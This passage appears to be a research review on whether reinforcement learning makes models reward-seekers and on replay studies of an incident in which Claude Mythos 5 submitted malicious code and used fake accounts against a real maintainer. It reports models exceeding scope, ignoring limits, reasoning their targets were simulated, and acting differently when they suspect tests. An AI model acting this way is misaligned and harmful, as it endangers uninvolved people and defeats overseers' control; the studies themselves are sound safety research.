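The early checkpoint's answers to direct questions suggest that its smaller gap isn't due to learning the documents less well. But the late checkpoint used the information more during tasks. On ten of the 14 sets, among the 20% of responses with the longest reasoning, the late checkpoint mentioned a party's preference about 11% of the time and the early one about 1%.

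Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The grader's advantage still grew against all three parties, with probabilities of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on those ten sets, and responses that mention the documents may be unusual in other ways. Thinking about the grader more often may also be part of becoming a reward-seeker, so removing its effect could hide some of what the researchers want to measure.

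The documents in the honesty experiment also make honesty more prominent, regardless of who they say wants it. This probably explains why both copies of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than before. An effect that lowers the log-odds equally in both copies can't explain the gap between them. But it makes the late checkpoint's 87% harder to interpret, because the added prominence of honesty may have pushed the rate down while the grader's supposed preference for completion pushed it back up.

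The late checkpoint might also find it more believable that a grader cares about coding style than that executives do. When the researchers asked both checkpoints to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale, the late one gave ratings 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, and the drop was not clearly larger for documents about any one party. The researchers call this weak evidence because a model's rating may not match how much training on a document changes its beliefs.

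Another possibility is that a grader is more closely associated with code than users or executives are. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so. The honesty results make this explanation less likely, because keeping a promise isn't a matter of coding style.

Each rate comes from a single trained copy, so its error bars cover variation across the roughly 300 test responses but not between training runs. In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, five repeated runs ended within 4 points of each other, though any two shared more than 80% of their documents. Variation of that size couldn't produce the late checkpoint's 78-point difference, but the early checkpoint's 16-point difference is less certain.

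The models could also have suspected that the documents were fake. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for such doubts and found one, from a model trained to cheat. This search can find only doubts that a model writes down. A more capable model might also notice the change to its beliefs and hide how it would normally act.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A model could value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for instance to keep developers from retraining it after a low score. The method can't distinguish these, because both kinds of model follow the grader. Researchers could try to separate them by instilling the belief that the grader still gives scores but nobody will use them. A model that values the score itself should still pursue it, while one that only wants to avoid retraining would have no reason to.

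Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. The comparison also covers only the parties in the documents. Højmark and colleagues say that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior, might influence a model more than the grader does.

### Evidence from other models

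The rise comes from one training run, and the first attempt to repeat the study on another model didn't find it. That attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) by the LessWrong user vigji, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

This counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence that Olmo isn't a reward-seeker, since Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable results and warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup. A version of Olmo trained to please its grader would be a good positive control, because if the method found no reward-seeking in that version either, the setup would more likely be the problem.

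Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. This shows that a model can represent its grader without mentioning it, but not that it follows the grader against its developers' wishes.

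### Why training might spread reward-seeking

A tendency can spread in reinforcement learning without anyone rewarding it directly. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task, and that these attempts succeed 50% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training reproduced attempts in proportion to their success, the share in which the model thinks about its grader would rise to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.32) ≈ 24% after one round and about 70% after ten.

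Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post that uses a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose each round of training in an environment multiplies the odds of a trick that works only there by 1.25, and each round in any environment multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by 1.1. After 100 rounds in a single environment, the trick's odds have grown far more. If the 100 rounds are split evenly across 50 environments, each trick gets only two rounds and its odds grow by a factor of about 1.6, while the odds of thinking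 about the grader grow by a factor of about 13,800. This assumes that the habit of thinking about the grader carries over fully from one environment to the next.

Training can also spread a trait that isn't rewarded itself, if the trait tends to accompany something that is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates this with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The chance of a reward depends only on an action's hidden quality, but the trait is more common among the better actions. Training that favors those actions should therefore make the trait more common too. o3's sensitivity to its grader could have grown in the same way, for example if that sensitivity tends to accompany more careful reasoning.

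An experiment on another model suggests that attention to the grader can directly increase reward. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Fable 5's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. But steering can make a model worse in general, so they would need to compare this drop with the effect of equally strong steering in an unrelated direction.

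## Claude Mythos 5 and evidence that its targets were real people

Højmark and colleagues used training to change what o3 believed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization that tests AI models, instead edited the notes that a model called Claude Mythos 5 was working from. Its researchers wanted to find out whether the model would stop attacking a target once the notes described the target as a real person.

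The attack happened in July 2026, while the institute was testing how well AI agents can break into simulated computer networks. In these *capture-the-flag* challenges, an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to get in by the permitted routes and turned to an unrelated software project on the public internet. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute reports that the incident caused no real-world harm (AISI, 2026).

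The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It hadn't told them to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty" and the institute acknowledging that its design choices partly enabled it.

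In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the attack might show only that it was mistaken about the facts.

### Replaying the moment before the attack

A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made such a summary of the real transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones, then made up to 16 further edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved.

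Some edits added facts, such as that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise and that the attack would have consequences for real people. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a staged target. One edit added that the maintainer was not an authorized target, and another added that no machine in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag.

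The model then resumed the task for up to 50 turns. Another language model made up the results of its commands, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers counted a run as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

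After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking just as often. With all 16 edits, it continued in all 25 runs, which puts its true rate in this situation above about 89%, at 95% confidence. The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack the maintainer and to undo anything already done. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

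### Facts about the victims and an order to stop

If Anthropic intended a model that doesn't harm bystanders, the 16 edits are task-changing, and the model's actions were excessively invariant to them. Its answers did change with the edits, so they serve as a positive control showing that the model perceived the edits. The instruction not to attack is a second control, showing that the model could stop when text in the summary told it to.

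Mythos 5 ignored a limit on its task as well as evidence about its victims, since one of the 16 edits stated that the maintainer was out of scope. That limit was one line among many. The later section had its own heading, repeated that the maintainer was real and out of scope, and gave a direct order. Any of these differences could explain the section's effect, so the results don't establish that the model obeys prohibitions and disregards victims. To help separate these explanations, researchers could test an equally prominent section that describes the victims but gives no order, or a version with the order and none of the 16 edits.

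Mythos 5 doesn't always stay within explicit limits either. The instructions for some of the original challenges mistakenly prohibited attacking the network needed for the intended solution. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The edit about the flag makes the result harder to interpret. Even a model that cared only about the flag would have had a reason to drop an attack that couldn't lead to it. Mythos 5 may not have believed the edited line, or it may have had no better idea. It may also have been following its own plan, because the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps. The model followed that plan every time until the researchers added a direct order.

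Momentum of this kind would fit XenoSpectrum's account of the investigations, in which recognizing harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The researchers could test for this momentum by removing the attack from the summary's list of next steps and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Indifference to harm

One explanation is that Mythos 5 gives little weight to harm when it is trying to finish a task. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues replayed, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

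In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four similar incidents in tests built by an outside partner. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Several times, the model noticed signs that its internet connection was live and reasoned that its plan would succeed whether or not it was in a simulation. Anthropic calls this tendency *recklessness*, a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

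If the model were indifferent to harming people, it would have had little reason to spend so much effort arguing that its targets weren't real, except perhaps to satisfy whoever might read its reasoning.

### A convenient belief

Both investigations found signs of what the institute calls *motivated reasoning* and Anthropic calls *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for answering no. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have such files in their projects. It also cited the clock showing 2026 as evidence, though that was the correct year.

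The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is probably not the cause. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers treat this as a sign of motive, but the maintainer was real, so even an unbiased model's mistakes would mostly favor that conclusion. A fairer test would include cases where the target is part of the exercise, and cases where deciding that the target is simulated would stop the model from finishing its task.

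The way the answers changed over time is better evidence. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Its observations didn't justify the change. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed these observations and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and for a link in one. So Mythos 5's answers came to fit its actions, even though the evidence supported its earlier answers and should have led it to change what it was doing.

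Anthropic used a different control for its own incident, showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. The same model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

It's less clear that Mythos 5 believed its own arguments. It was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic's researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Analyses of its internal activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. In July, Anthropic said the attacks in its own incidents happened because the model believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now writes that it should not have made such strong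 claims based only on the model's stated beliefs.

The two investigations also got different results on how much evidence is enough to stop the model. In Anthropic's replays, making it clearer that the environment was real had no meaningful effect on the attack, but Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence became unambiguous. In the institute's replays, it continued even when the summary stated outright that real people would bear the consequences. The tests used different incidents and edits, and the institute's summary still contained the attack plan. Anthropic's result is a reason not to conclude that facts about victims can never change what Mythos 5 does.

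### Training that works for questions but not for long tasks

Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that Anthropic's *alignment training*, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, carried over well to direct questions but poorly to a long and difficult task. A model could then answer questions about harm correctly and still act as if it had never considered harm. This is compatible with the other two explanations, since it describes how a model could become careless or biased only while working.

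The main evidence for this explanation is the same gap between answers and actions that it is supposed to explain. The researchers had no access to the details of Anthropic's training and call their evidence on causes relatively indirect. They could learn more by giving Mythos 5 the same facts in a task with only a few steps. If it stopped in that task but not after many hours of failed attempts, the length or difficulty of the task would be a likely cause.

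A direct question also makes the model think about harm, which it may not do on its own. To test whether this matters, the researchers could leave the question and the model's answer in the record, then let the task continue. If the model had merely failed to think of the maintainer, it should now stop. Forgetfulness could not explain an attack that came right after the model wrote that a real person would be harmed.

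The institute and Anthropic give somewhat different accounts of where the bias came from. Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesize that training favored models that reach whatever conclusion helps complete the task, regardless of the evidence. Anthropic found no single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but the rate did not rise during training, which it takes as a sign that its training environments don't directly reward such reasoning. Adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which supports the idea that the original training covered too few situations of this kind.

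### Other models in the same position

The institute also replayed the incident with other models. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of 2,250 runs, which had between 0 and 16 edits. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that this would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked.

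The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and little or no gap for the other models. A model might agree that an attack would harm some real person without accepting that this particular maintainer was real.

These models were also continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had planned and begun. To find out whether they would start one themselves, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Each run began with a summary of many failed attempts on the permitted target, with no attack on an outsider under way. The table shows how often each model attempted to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in runs where it held back:

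| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

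GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were both at 0%. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it judged the attack too difficult, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never started an attack in these challenges, yet they often continued the one Mythos 5 had begun. This could mean they are better at avoiding such a plan than at abandoning one. But the two tests also used different scenarios and counted different things as an attack. In the replay, preparing an attack was enough to count.

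In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked significantly less often, so it was sensitive to evidence about permission.

### When the model suspects a test

All these replays were simulations, and a model that realizes this may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that distort the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no victims, in which case the test will overestimate how often it would attack real people. If the model thinks it is in an alignment test, it may behave better than it otherwise would, and the test will underestimate the danger.

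GPT-6 Astra had the first suspicion most often. In the 100 challenges, it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which was true. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and every other model in fewer than 10%. A model that thinks its whole environment is invented has little reason to believe an added sentence saying the maintainer is real, just as the delivery robot could reasonably ignore a label it had learned not to trust. If the model's action didn't change, that wouldn't show how it treats people it believes are real. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays. Its 32% in the table is still evidence that it exceeds its instructions, because the attacks were out of scope even within the simulation.

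This is a smaller problem for Mythos 5, which in only 9% of the replays considered whether its command results were simulated. It often claimed that the maintainer was a planted character, but the edits were meant to correct that belief. Its written reasoning may not include everything that affected its behavior, so the 9% could be an underestimate.

Suspicion of an alignment test matters more for the newer Claude models. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, while its successors did so much more often. This may partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, since the researchers noticed that such reasoning generally led a model not to attack. They can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

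XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic gives more credit to improved training. Anthropic's September assessment was also cautious. In a simulated challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic replicated its own Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, Anthropic hesitates to apply the result to the real world.

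The same statement was false in July, when Mythos 5 called a real person simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects an alignment test, because the model may not suspect one in ordinary use.

Developers also want a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this *evaluation invariance*, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask for it too. Anthropic's audits use a model's internal activations to judge whether awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. By this measure, awareness shaped a choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later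 Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

Researchers could test this by repeating the replays while steering a model's activations away from its representation of being tested. If Opus 5.5 still refused to attack, its better record would more likely be due to its training.
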